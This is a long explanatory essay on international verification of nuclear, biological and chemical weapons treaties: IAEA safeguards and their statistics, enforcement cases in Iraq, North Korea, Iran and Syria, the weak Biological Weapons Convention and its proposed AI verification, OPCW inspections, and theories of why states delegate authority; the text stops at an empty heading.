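Inspectors measure nuclear material in "significant quantities". One significant quantity is roughly the amount from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded", according to the IAEA glossary, as quoted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20 percent uranium-235), or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium below that level. These figures allow for manufacturing losses, so a bomb can contain less. The Nagasaki bomb held about 6 kilograms of plutonium.

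In June 2025, for example, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. That contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or 10.6 significant quantities of 25 kilograms each. The agency's Director General, Rafael Grossi, has said the stockpile could be enough for up to ten bombs.

The other important number is detection time, the longest that a theft or diversion should go unnoticed. It roughly matches the time a state would need to turn the material into bomb parts. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center explains that the IAEA makes the pessimistic assumption that the state has already built the secret workshops, tested the process and made every other component of the weapon. The usual goals are one month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for used reactor fuel, and one year for low-enriched uranium. Baruch had expected a state that seized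 a plant to need up to a year, so there is now much less time to respond.

To find out whether anything is missing, inspectors check a plant's books much as an auditor checks a warehouse. Here is an invented plant that handles plutonium:

| Over one year | Plutonium |
|---|---|
| Stock at the start | 20 kg |
| Received | 150 kg |
| Shipped out | 145 kg |
| Should remain | 25 kg |
| Inspectors measure | 22 kg |
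| Unaccounted for | 3 kg |

The missing 3 kilograms may be stuck in pipes, or may just be measurement error. Suppose the errors for the whole year have a standard deviation of 1.5 kilograms, which is 1 percent of what the plant received. If inspectors accept a false alarm in 5 percent of years, they should ask for an explanation when more than about 2.5 kilograms (1.645 × 1.5) is missing, as it is here. If someone took a significant quantity, 8 kilograms, inspectors would detect the loss more than 99.9 percent of the time.

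Accounting works much less well in a large plant. A commercial reprocessing plant may separate 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year. With the same 1 percent error, the standard deviation is 80 kilograms and the alarm threshold is about 132. A loss of 8 kilograms would set off the alarm only about 6 percent of the time, hardly more often than a false alarm would occur with no loss. Closing the books every month would raise the chance to about one in three if the whole loss fell within a single month. Inspectors therefore also rely on cameras, seals and surprise visits. In 1946 Lilienthal's consultants argued that large national plants would be too hard to police by inspection, and these figures support that argument for bulk plutonium.

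### From the inspectors to the Security Council

The IAEA can judge violations but has almost no means of punishing them. Under its statute, a case goes through four steps:

1. Inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board.
2. The Board decides whether there is non-compliance and calls on the state to remedy it at once.
3. The Board reports the case to all members, the General Assembly and the Security Council.
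4. If the state still does not comply, the Board can cut off the agency's assistance and ask for equipment back. The agency's members can also suspend the state's membership rights by a two-thirds vote.

Only the Security Council can go further.

Inspectors are unlikely to find a finished bomb. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, explains that the diplomats who drafted the standard safeguards agreement in the early 1970s allowed for this. Its paragraph 19 lets the Board report a state if the agency "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion", so a state that shuts out inspectors cannot escape a finding by pointing to the lack of proof. Before reporting a state, the Board must give it every reasonable opportunity to offer reassurance. Carlson thinks that when the agency cannot establish what material was for, the Board should also ask whether diversion is more likely than not.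 But if a state blocks inspection altogether, he considers the obstruction sufficient for a finding.

By 2022 the Board had reported six states: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. Romania's case was unusual because its new government had itself revealed what the old dictatorship had done. South Korea and Egypt had also failed to declare nuclear work, but the Board made no finding against either. Carlson points to poor training and weak national regulators in both countries. Still, "non-compliance" has no agreed definition, so the Board can treat friends more gently than opponents.

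### 1974: India and the suppliers

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device. Its plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied, with heavy water from the United States, on the understanding that India would use it for peaceful purposes. India called the test a peaceful explosion. It had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the reactor was not under IAEA safeguards, so the Board had no violation to report.

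Countries that sold nuclear technology responded by agreeing on rules among themselves. Seven of them, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London in 1975, and in 1978 they published a list of items they would export only under safeguards. Their Nuclear Suppliers Group has no treaty or inspectors. It decides by consensus, and each government enforces the rules through its own export licences.

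Many developing countries saw the Nuclear Suppliers Group as a cartel that took back part of what the Non-Proliferation Treaty had promised them. The suppliers gave up some sales but very little authority, which helps explain why they could agree within a few years. The group also made an exception in 2008 at the urging of a powerful member, the United States, when it exempted India from its requirement that a buyer accept inspection of all its nuclear facilities.

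### 1991: what inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors regularly checked the material it declared without finding anything wrong. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, inspectors discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, the research complex they had been visiting. They had no effective way to search for what Iraq had not declared.

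The Board responded first by interpreting the agency's existing powers broadly. In 1992 it affirmed that inspectors could demand special inspections at undeclared sites. Carlson finds a legal basis for this in the treaty and the standard agreement, which require safeguards on all nuclear material, declared or not.

The larger change was the Additional Protocol, whose model text the Board approved in 1997. A state that accepts it must describe its whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to waste, along with research and factories that involve no nuclear material, such as those making centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit the places it describes at 24 hours' notice, or sometimes two hours'. They can also wipe surfaces for dust, since a few particles of enriched uranium may reveal work done years earlier.

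Each state has to agree to the protocol separately. According to the IAEA, it was in force in 136 states by about 2021, more than two-thirds of those with safeguards agreements. Brazil has long refused it, arguing that the nuclear powers should first make progress on disarmament. Iraq's deception thus persuaded most governments to accept more inspection, but none of the treaties was amended to penalize states that refused.

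### Three violators

Iraq, North Korea and Iran had all accepted the same basic treaty obligations. The enforcement they met was very different:

| | Iraq | North Korea | Iran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board finds non-compliance | 1991 | 1993 | 2005 and 2025 |
| Security Council | Orders disarmament, with sanctions until it is complete | First sanctions in 2006, after a nuclear test | Sanctions from 2006, eased in 2016, restored in 2025 |
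| Attacks by other states | 1981, 1991, 1998, 2003 | None since the finding | 2025 and 2026 |
| Result | No nuclear weapons | Nuclear weapons, no inspectors | Damaged plants, missing uranium |

#### Iraq after resolution 687

In April 1991 the Security Council adopted resolution 687 under Chapter VII, and Iraq accepted it as a condition of the ceasefire. The IAEA was to remove or destroy everything Iraq could use to make a nuclear weapon, while a special UN commission dealt with biological and chemical weapons and missiles. Sanctions would remain until the work was done. Inspectors now had much of the authority in Iraq that they would have had worldwide under the Baruch Plan.

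Iraq resisted the inspections. In June 1991 its soldiers fired warning shots when inspectors photographed a convoy carrying enrichment equipment. In September they held a team of inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days to recover documents about the weapons programme. The inspectors still dismantled the nuclear programme over the following years. They left in December 1998, just before the United States and the United Kingdom bombed Iraq over its lack of cooperation, and did not return for almost four years.

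In November 2002, with American troops gathering in the region, the Council unanimously gave Iraq a final chance to comply, and Iraq readmitted inspectors. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA's Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Council that the inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and the United Kingdom could not win a resolution authorizing war but invaded two weeks later. The American-led team that then searched Iraq confirmed the inspectors' finding, concluding that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991.

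#### North Korea's exit

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. The inspectors' samples suggested that it had separated more plutonium than it admitted. In February 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection of two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused and announced in March that it would leave the treaty. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council. China opposed sanctions, and the Council only called on North Korea to reconsider.

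The United States negotiated instead. Under a 1994 agreement, North Korea suspended its withdrawal and froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. The agreement collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused it of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December, announced its final withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006.

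The Council imposed sanctions only after North Korea's first nuclear test. North Korea has since carried out five more tests, and the Council tightened the sanctions after later tests, but they did not make North Korea disarm. Since 2022 Russia and China have blocked further measures, and in March 2024 a Russian veto ended the work of the UN experts who monitored the existing sanctions. Even before it had a bomb, North Korea could threaten Seoul with artillery, which made attacking its reactors much riskier than attacking Iraq's.

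#### Iran from agreement to war

In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building undeclared nuclear plants. The International Atomic Energy Agency's Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and referred it to the Security Council in February 2006. Russia and China were then willing to support sanctions, and the Council imposed several rounds.

These helped produce the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran, the permanent members, Germany and the European Union. For 15 years Iran would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent and keep a stock of at most 300 kilograms. It would also apply the Additional Protocol and let inspectors monitor centrifuge production and uranium mills. The Council lifted most sanctions but added a "snapback" mechanism. If a party to the deal complained of serious non-performance, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council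 voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could therefore restore the sanctions by using its veto, which can normally block them.

The United States left the deal in 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was within the deal's limits. Iran began to exceed them the next year, stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2021 and enriched uranium to 60 percent. Meanwhile, the IAEA was investigating traces of uranium at undeclared sites, and on 12 June 2025 its Board again found Iran in non-compliance. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities the next day (Geo News, *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral*, 2026), and the United States joined in later that month. Iran's parliament passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

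France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered snapback, and the sanctions returned on 27 September 2025. They freeze Iranian assets, prohibit arms deals and penalize missile development. Russia and China call the procedure illegal. The Council authorized a panel of experts to monitor the sanctions, but members never approved the experts the Secretary-General proposed, according to Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). In September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate. The veto could not stop snapback from restoring the sanctions, but making them work still required new Council votes.

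On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, killing its Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, and starting a longer war. *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation and access* (Liechtenstein, 2026) reported the Board's next move. On 10 June, a day of American airstrikes, the Board voted 21 to 3, with ten abstentions, to call access and information "essential and urgent". The standard safeguards agreement uses this wording for such demands.

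The Board referred Iran to the Security Council on 9 September by 23 votes to 3, with Russia, China and Niger opposed and eight members abstaining. The statute requires the Board to report non-compliance but sets no deadline. MyJoyOnline reported in 2025 that diplomats expected to need a second resolution. The referral came fifteen months after the finding of non-compliance, compared with five months in 2005–2006. Russia and China could not stop the referral, but they can veto any action the Council proposes. When Grossi addressed the Council on 27 October, many observers saw the referral as "largely symbolic", according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

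By mid-November inspectors had not returned to any of the bombed sites. They had seen only the undamaged power station at Bushehr, most recently in September. They should normally check highly enriched uranium every month, but nobody had verified Iran's for 17 months. Iran had also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan in June 2025, and inspectors had planned to visit it on the day the strikes began. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that the agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds any nuclear material.

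### Iran's case and the Western reply

Iran argues that others are punishing it for a situation of which it is the victim. Its foreign ministry blames the attacks for what the Board calls non-compliance, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026), and resents the agency's failure to condemn them. Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, told the Board in September that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible". In November, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), he said that blaming Iran would reverse cause and effect. Iran also accuses Western members of the Security Council of a double standard for demanding inspections while staying silent about the strikes.

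Iran's most practical worry is that anything it tells inspectors about where its uranium is could leak and help someone bomb it. The United States has offered up to $20 million for details of the nuclear programme, and its president has publicly threatened further attacks. American intelligence has exploited UN inspections before, using the special commission on Iraq's biological and chemical weapons in the 1990s as cover for eavesdropping on the Iraqi government.

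The Western governments answer that safeguards are a legal duty, and the American ambassador called them "not optional". The Board's finding came before the first strike and concerned older failures to cooperate. The governments also deny that the sites are too dangerous to inspect. According to their joint statement of 19 November, Grossi has repeatedly said that there is "no current technical reason" to keep inspectors out (quoted in Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

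Carlson notes that the safeguards agreement lets a state limit access temporarily for good reason, such as a serious safety problem, but the state must promptly work out another way for the agency to do its job. This supports Iran on delaying visits to wrecked buildings during a war. It gives much less support to withholding a report on where the uranium is, since reporting does not require anyone to enter a damaged tunnel. Iran has nevertheless refused to provide updated reports on its material, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

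The IAEA accepts part of each side's argument. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, the agency called the situation after the attacks "unprecedented" in its November report, but also said it could not rule out that declared material had been diverted. It suggested that inspectors return gradually. Iran says it will resume full safeguards when conditions allow, and President Masoud Pezeshkian has offered verification as part of a wider diplomatic agreement.

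### Does force help inspectors?

Force, or the threat of it, has sometimes led states to accept inspections or give up weapons programmes. Iraq accepted the most intrusive inspections in history because it had lost a war, and accepted inspections again in 2002 because another war was close. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in December 2003, nine months after the invasion of Iraq, although it had been seeking a way out of sanctions for years. North Korea was not attacked, and it built nuclear weapons. Defenders of the strikes on Iran can add that the Security Council would have done nothing, because Russia and China would have vetoed any serious measure.

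Strikes can also destroy plants that inspectors can only watch. The June 2025 strikes wrecked or badly damaged all three enrichment plants that Iran was known to be operating. In October 2026, Grossi told the Security Council that he saw no evidence of repairs, according to Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026). But the strikes left Iran's highly enriched uranium, the hardest part of a bomb to make, unaccounted for. Before the attack, inspectors knew how much there was and could check it.

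The longer record is also discouraging. In 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, which was under IAEA safeguards, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the raid pushed Iraq into a determined secret weapons programme, though it also forced Iraq onto a slower technical path. Inspectors failed to notice this programme for a decade. In Libya, rebels killed the country's leader in 2011 during a NATO air campaign. North Korea's government has often cited Iraq and Libya as reasons to keep its nuclear weapons.

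The timing and purpose of force seem to matter more than the amount. In 1991 and 2002 the threat of force supported a demand by the Security Council, and Iraq had some reason to think that letting inspectors in might avert an attack. Iraq readmitted them in November 2002, but the invasion came anyway the following March. In 2025 Israel struck one day after the Board's finding, before the Board had referred the case to the Council. A government could reasonably conclude that inspection exposes its facilities without protecting them. That makes accepting inspectors a greater sacrifice of sovereignty, especially for states with powerful enemies, which are often the ones the IAEA most needs to inspect.

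## From 1972: biological and chemical weapons

Governments first dealt with poison gas and disease together. The Geneva Protocol of 1925, agreed after the gas attacks of the First World War, prohibits using chemical or bacteriological weapons in war but not owning them, and many states reserved the right to retaliate in kind. In 1968 Britain proposed a separate ban on biological weapons, because a chemical ban would need inspections that the superpowers could not agree on. Each kind of weapon eventually got its own convention, though only the chemical one has inspectors. Unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, both conventions place the same obligations on all their members, including the permanent members of the Security Council.

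### A ban without inspectors

The decisive event behind the Biological Weapons Convention was President Richard Nixon's announcement in November 1969 that the United States would give up its biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same. No attack or accident prompted the convention. Nixon's advisers considered germs slow, unpredictable and hard to control, and the country had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A worldwide ban would also discourage poorer countries from acquiring a cheap weapon of mass destruction. American officials therefore thought the United States would lose little even if others cheated.

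The Soviet Union would not accept inspectors on its territory, and few Western officials believed that inspectors could find a secret germ laboratory. A British draft of 1969 would at least have let the UN Secretary-General investigate alleged attacks, but the superpowers left this out of the identical drafts they submitted in 1971. The convention opened for signature in April 1972. It needed 22 ratifications, including those of the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom, and took effect in March 1975. France and China did not join until 1984.

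Parties promise never to develop, produce or stockpile germs or toxins except for peaceful purposes and in quantities that fit those purposes. According to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), this wording covers pathogens that nobody has discovered yet. But it makes legality depend on a laboratory's intentions, which Lilienthal's consultants had tried to avoid in 1946.

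A party that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, which may investigate. If the suspect is a permanent member, it can veto the investigation.

### Sverdlovsk and the Soviet programme

The Soviet Union broke the convention. Within about two years of signing, it had set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes that looked like a civilian drug company and developed weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox. Military laboratories did similar work. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people.

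On 2 April 1979, a military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, accidentally released anthrax spores into the air. At least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States publicly raised its suspicions in March 1980, during the convention's first review conference, but no government took the case to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet explanation was also hard to disprove because people can catch anthrax from infected animals, and some leading American scientists found it plausible for years.

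Proof came only after the Soviet Union collapsed. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the military was responsible. A team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson then interviewed victims' families and mapped where the victims had been that day. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. In 1994 the team estimated that the plant had released less than a gram of spores, and possibly only a few milligrams.

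Sverdlovsk achieved little as a warning shot, because only the Soviet government knew what had happened, and it had the most reason to hide it. In 1986 the members agreed to send each other annual reports on their laboratories and on unusual outbreaks, which is the lowest step on the ladder of powers. The Soviet programme kept growing, and Western governments learned its true size from a scientist who defected in 1989. Russia later let American and British visitors into former Biopreparat sites, but never into its military laboratories.

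### Why the United States rejected the protocol

The Soviet and Iraqi programmes persuaded most members that the convention needed inspectors, and in 1995 they began negotiating a protocol that would provide them. By the spring of 2001 the chairman had a compromise text of about 200 pages. Under it, states would declare their biodefence programmes, high-security laboratories and vaccine plants. A new agency would visit some of these at random and could investigate suspected violations.

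On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the text and said that redrafting could not fix it. American officials argued that visits would put companies' trade secrets at risk. A drug firm's most valuable property may be a strain of microbe, and an inspector could carry away a sample on a swab. The American pharmaceutical industry had lobbied against random visits.

Officials also worried that a list of the country's vaccines and detectors would show an enemy which germs the country could not defend against. The Soviet Union had objected to the uranium survey in 1946 for a similar reason. Some biodefence work would also have been awkward to explain. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed that the CIA had built a model of a Soviet germ bomb, and that the Pentagon planned to make a modified strain of anthrax. The government called these projects defensive and therefore legal.

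The remaining objection was that inspection would not catch cheats. A government could leave a laboratory off its declaration, and an inspector at a declared one could not easily tell vaccine research from weapons research. Lewis (2026) mentions in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* that earlier negotiators considered restricting breweries, because brewing equipment can also grow germs for weapons.

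Supporters of the protocol, including most of America's European allies, replied that the text let host countries protect sensitive information, and that even imperfect visits would make cheating riskier. They could point to Iraq, where UN inspectors in the 1990s worked out from trade records that the country had imported tens of tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals needed. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made biological weapons agents. But getting that admission took four years, and the inspectors had powers that only a defeated country would accept.

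The United States was probably right that random visits would not reliably find a hidden laboratory, but that is a weaker argument for having no visits at all. Biopreparat did much of its work in institutes that were presented as civilian, where the prospect of visits would have hindered it.

Weeks after the American refusal, someone posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and senators, and five people died. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory. The US government did not change its position after the attack, and in December 2001 it proposed ending the negotiations.

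### Four staff and an AI proposal

The convention had 189 members by September 2025 but still has no international organization of its own. Its four-person Implementation Support Unit organizes meetings and collects states' annual reports. The record number of states reporting in a year was 113 (BWC Implementation Support Unit, 2025). The convention's whole budget for 2023 was $2.1 million (€1.9 million), according to the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA (2024).

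The complaint procedure has fared no better. Russia was the first state to use it. In 2022 it accused the United States and Ukraine of biological weapons activity and asked the Security Council to investigate. Only Russia and China voted in favour. The United States, the United Kingdom and France voted against, and the ten elected members abstained. Arms Control Today (2024) lists the Russian accusations among the events that led the convention's members to discuss verification again. At the end of 2022 they set up a working group to strengthen the convention.

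On 23 September 2025 President Donald Trump told the General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The announcement was surprising after more than two decades of American reluctance. Russia called the idea "brilliant". Fluegel (2025) argued in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* that diplomats should use the political opening, even though no expert expected AI to solve verification by itself. Some experts think true verification of biology may be impossible.

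Little has come of the proposal. The government published no plan and submitted no working paper to the December 2025 talks, according to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*. Instead, it held a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December. The official flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), lists "What exactly is AI?" among the topics. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, suggested that AI could help states fill in their annual reports, flag worrying research and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned verification again only at the end, and did not connect it to AI.

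By February 2026 the working group had reached consensus that the review conference due in 2027 should set up another group, on compliance and verification. The United States wanted the new group to look only at the basic ban and the duty to destroy weapons. Many other states wanted a wider scope, and some wanted to check whether rich countries were sharing biological technology as promised. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that in August the American delegation questioned the words "legally-binding".

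By the end of that session, delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 percent of the draft report. All of it remains provisional because the group decides by consensus, so any member can still reject the whole report. Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions. The group's final session opened on 7 December 2026 with a video message from Secretary-General António Guterres, who pointed out that the convention still has no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). Even if the session succeeds, members will have agreed only to discuss verification further.

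### How chemical inspection works

The Chemical Weapons Convention took much longer to negotiate. Iraq's use of gas strengthened the case for it. Iraq gassed Iranian troops throughout the 1980s and, in March 1988, its own Kurdish citizens in Halabja, where several thousand people died. The Soviet Union removed another obstacle in 1987 by accepting mandatory inspections. The convention opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in April 1997. It needed 65 ratifications, which could come from any states, so no single government could stop it from taking effect. It now has 193 members. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan have not joined.

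The Chemical Weapons Convention's agency is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, with about 500 staff. A new member must declare its chemical weapons and the plants that made them within 30 days, and destroy them while inspectors watch. Members declared 72,304 tonnes, mostly held by Russia and the United States. The United States destroyed the last of this in July 2023, eleven years after the final deadline.

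The convention also covers ordinary industry, and sorts the chemicals that matter most into three lists, called schedules:

| | Examples | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX and mustard gas, which have almost no peaceful use | A state may hold at most one tonne in total, for purposes such as research and protection |
| Schedule 2 | Ingredients of weapons that industry uses in modest amounts | Plants above a threshold must declare their output and accept inspection |
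| Schedule 3 | Phosgene and other chemicals that industry makes in bulk | Declaration and inspection, with higher thresholds |

Inspectors also visit plants that make other organic chemicals, since many of these plants could switch to making weapons. The OPCW normally makes 241 industry visits a year, but its draft budget for 2026 allowed for only 210. India's *Administrative and Financial Matters*, a statement to the OPCW's governing council, opposed the cut. With about 5,000 sites open to inspection, inspectors visit the average plant about once in twenty years, though they visit the riskier ones much more often. For 2025 the OPCW (2024) budgeted €33.9 million for verification and inspections, about eighteen times the biological convention's entire budget for 2023.

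If a member suspects a secret site, it can demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if 31 of its members vote against it within twelve hours. The accused state may cover equipment and papers unrelated to chemical weapons, and it can wait up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive before letting them into the site.

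No state has ever requested a challenge inspection. A government that did so would have to reveal some of its intelligence, might find nothing and could provoke a demand for an inspection in return. Even after someone used a Russian-developed nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, Britain asked the OPCW only to confirm what the substance was. A 1998 US law weakens the power further by letting the president refuse a challenge inspection on national security grounds.

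The chemical industry's support made this much easier. Companies helped design the inspections and tried them out in their plants during the negotiations. They had been embarrassed by reports that Western firms had supplied Iraq, and the convention's trade rules gave them a financial reason to want their governments to join. Members may not trade Schedule 1 chemicals with non-members, and since 2000 the ban has also covered most Schedule 2 chemicals. When the US Senate was considering ratification in 1997, the American industry association warned that staying out could cost $600 million a year in exports. Joining the biological convention brings no comparable commercial advantage.

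### Syria

Syria had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention when rockets carrying sarin hit Ghouta, near Damascus, on 21 August 2013. The American government put the death toll at 1,429, and other estimates were lower. UN investigators already in the country confirmed the use of sarin, but their mandate did not allow them to say who had fired the rockets. The United States blamed the Syrian government and threatened air strikes. Russia, Syria's ally, then negotiated an alternative with the United States, under which Syria would join the convention and give up its chemical weapons.

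On 27 September the Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 2118, which obliged Syria to cooperate. If Syria did not comply, the Council would impose measures under Chapter VII, but that would take another vote, which Russia could veto.

The disarmament was still impressive for a country in the middle of a civil war. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and ships had carried them out of the country by June 2014. Specialists destroyed the most dangerous ones aboard an American vessel at sea, and the last of the declared stock had been destroyed by January 2016.

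Chlorine attacks began in April 2014, before the removal was complete. Chlorine is a common industrial chemical that Syria did not have to declare, although using it as a weapon is illegal. In August 2015 the Council, with Russia's support, created a joint investigation by the United Nations and the OPCW to identify the attackers. It found the government responsible for several chlorine attacks and Islamic State for attacks with mustard gas.

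On 4 April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. The investigators concluded in October that the Syrian government was responsible. Part of their evidence was that impurities in the sarin matched an ingredient from the stockpile Syria had handed over. Russia objected that the team had not visited the site and had relied on samples of uncertain origin. In October and November it vetoed three attempts to extend the investigation, and the mandate ran out.

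Britain and its allies then went to the OPCW, where nobody has a veto. In June 2018 a special conference of members decided by 82 votes to 24 that the organization could itself identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The motion needed two-thirds of the votes cast, or 71. Russia, a permanent member of the Security Council, objected that only the Council could assign blame. The vote extended the OPCW's powers from inspecting to judging violations.

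Syria would not admit the new team, which worked from samples, munition fragments and interviews. By early 2023 it had blamed Syrian government forces for five attacks. In April 2021 OPCW members suspended Syria's right to vote in the organisation, the first time they had done this to any member. The Security Council never imposed the measures it had threatened in 2013.

Syria had also kept some of its programme hidden. After rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, the new government let inspectors in. Assad's government had declared 27 sites, but the OPCW suspected there were more than 100 to check.

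### Why chemical inspectors have more power

The two kinds of weapon differ in ways that matter to an inspector:

| | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| Amount needed for an attack | Usually kilograms to tonnes | Grams may be enough |
| After a state destroys its stock | It needs new ingredients, which leave trade records | It can regrow the stock from one vial |
| Evidence of an attack | Often residues that do not occur in nature | An outbreak that may look natural |
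| Secrets an inspector might take | Mostly details of the process, which a plant can cover up | Sometimes the microbe itself |

Quantity is probably the most important of these. Material accounting helps inspectors monitor uranium and chemicals, but it is of little use for a substance that reproduces. MP-IDSA notes that observers doubt it would work for biological weapons. Syria's chlorine attacks support this explanation, because chlorine is almost as common as laboratory equipment and the OPCW's inspectors could do little to prevent the attacks.

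Technology only partly explains the difference between the two treaties. In 1972 the Soviet Union was refusing inspectors for any kind of weapon, and by 1993 it no longer existed. The biological protocol had wide support in 2001, including from countries with large drug industries. Technical difficulty is a good reason to expect biological inspections to find less than chemical ones do, but it does not require limiting the biological convention's support unit to four people.

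Voting rules have widened the gap since then. In 2018, the OPCW's members could give it a new power with two-thirds of the votes cast, even though Russia voted against. The biological working group needs consensus, so any member of the convention can block a decision. Lewis concludes that talks on AI and biological weapons should not start at the United Nations, because each additional participant makes agreement harder. That is a fair criticism of bodies that require consensus, but the chemical convention has more members than the biological one, and they still expanded the OPCW's powers.

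## From 1984: theories and experiments on delegation

Governments have given chemical inspectors powers that they refused to give biological inspectors, and they accepted inspection of civilian reactors after rejecting international ownership of uranium mines. Political scientists have looked for general reasons why states accept outside authority in some cases and not others. Much of their debate goes back to *After Hegemony*, a 1984 book by the American political scientist Robert Keohane.

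### Do institutions matter, or only power?

Keohane wanted to know how governments could cooperate without a world government to hold them to their promises. He used the prisoner's dilemma from game theory. Each of two players gains by cheating, whatever the other does, but both are better off if neither cheats than if both do. Two countries in an arms race are often in this position. If they expect to deal with each other for many years, each can deter the other from cheating by threatening to retaliate.

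In Keohane's view, international institutions make such threats more effective. They spread information about who is complying, so governments can earn a reputation, and their written rules make it clearer what counts as cheating. They also handle many issues together, which gives each government more to lose and more to trade. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, summarizes the argument this way before criticizing it. The International Atomic Energy Agency fits this argument well, since its inspectors give all members information that each would otherwise have to get by spying.

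John Mearsheimer, another American political scientist, replied in *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994). He argued that powerful states create institutions to keep or increase their share of power, and that the institutions have little independent influence. Governments also ask who will gain more from a deal, because a rival may later use its larger gain against them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's exemption for the five permanent members is good evidence for his argument. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) treats advantage as an ordinary aim of arms control, alongside disarmament and stability. Policymakers have usually pursued several of these aims together, as the Nixon administration did when negotiating the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences.

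Mearsheimer's theory is less able to explain decisions that a great power opposes but cannot stop. Russia lost the 2018 vote on blaming states for chemical attacks, and neither Russia nor China could block the return of sanctions on Iran in 2025. He could answer that other powerful states wanted both results. Power seems to explain who gets an exemption better than it explains why governments write voting rules that may go against them.

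Fearon also argues that concern about unequal gains can block a deal only if the side that gains more cannot credibly promise not to exploit its new strength, and if the two sides cannot divide the benefits in a way that preserves the balance between them. He found little evidence of this in trade disputes between the United States, Europe and Japan. Weapons are a more plausible case, because a state that falls behind militarily may be unable to retaliate later.

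### The price of binding rules

In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal compared the benefits of binding rules with the loss of sovereignty they involve. They defined hard law as precise, binding obligations that a third party, such as a court, has authority to interpret and apply. A government that accepts hard law makes its promises more believable, because breaking them has worse consequences. But it also lets the third party decide unforeseen cases, so it cannot know in advance how much freedom it is giving up.

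States therefore often choose softer arrangements, with vaguer wording, voluntary rules or weak institutions. These are quicker to negotiate and easier to change as governments learn more, and Abbott and Snidal thought they could lead to harder law. They don't always do so. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention, for example, have never agreed to more than annual reports. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard Vs. Soft Law*, object that soft law can also undermine hard law, because a government that dislikes a binding rule may promote a softer one elsewhere to weaken it.

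### States as employers

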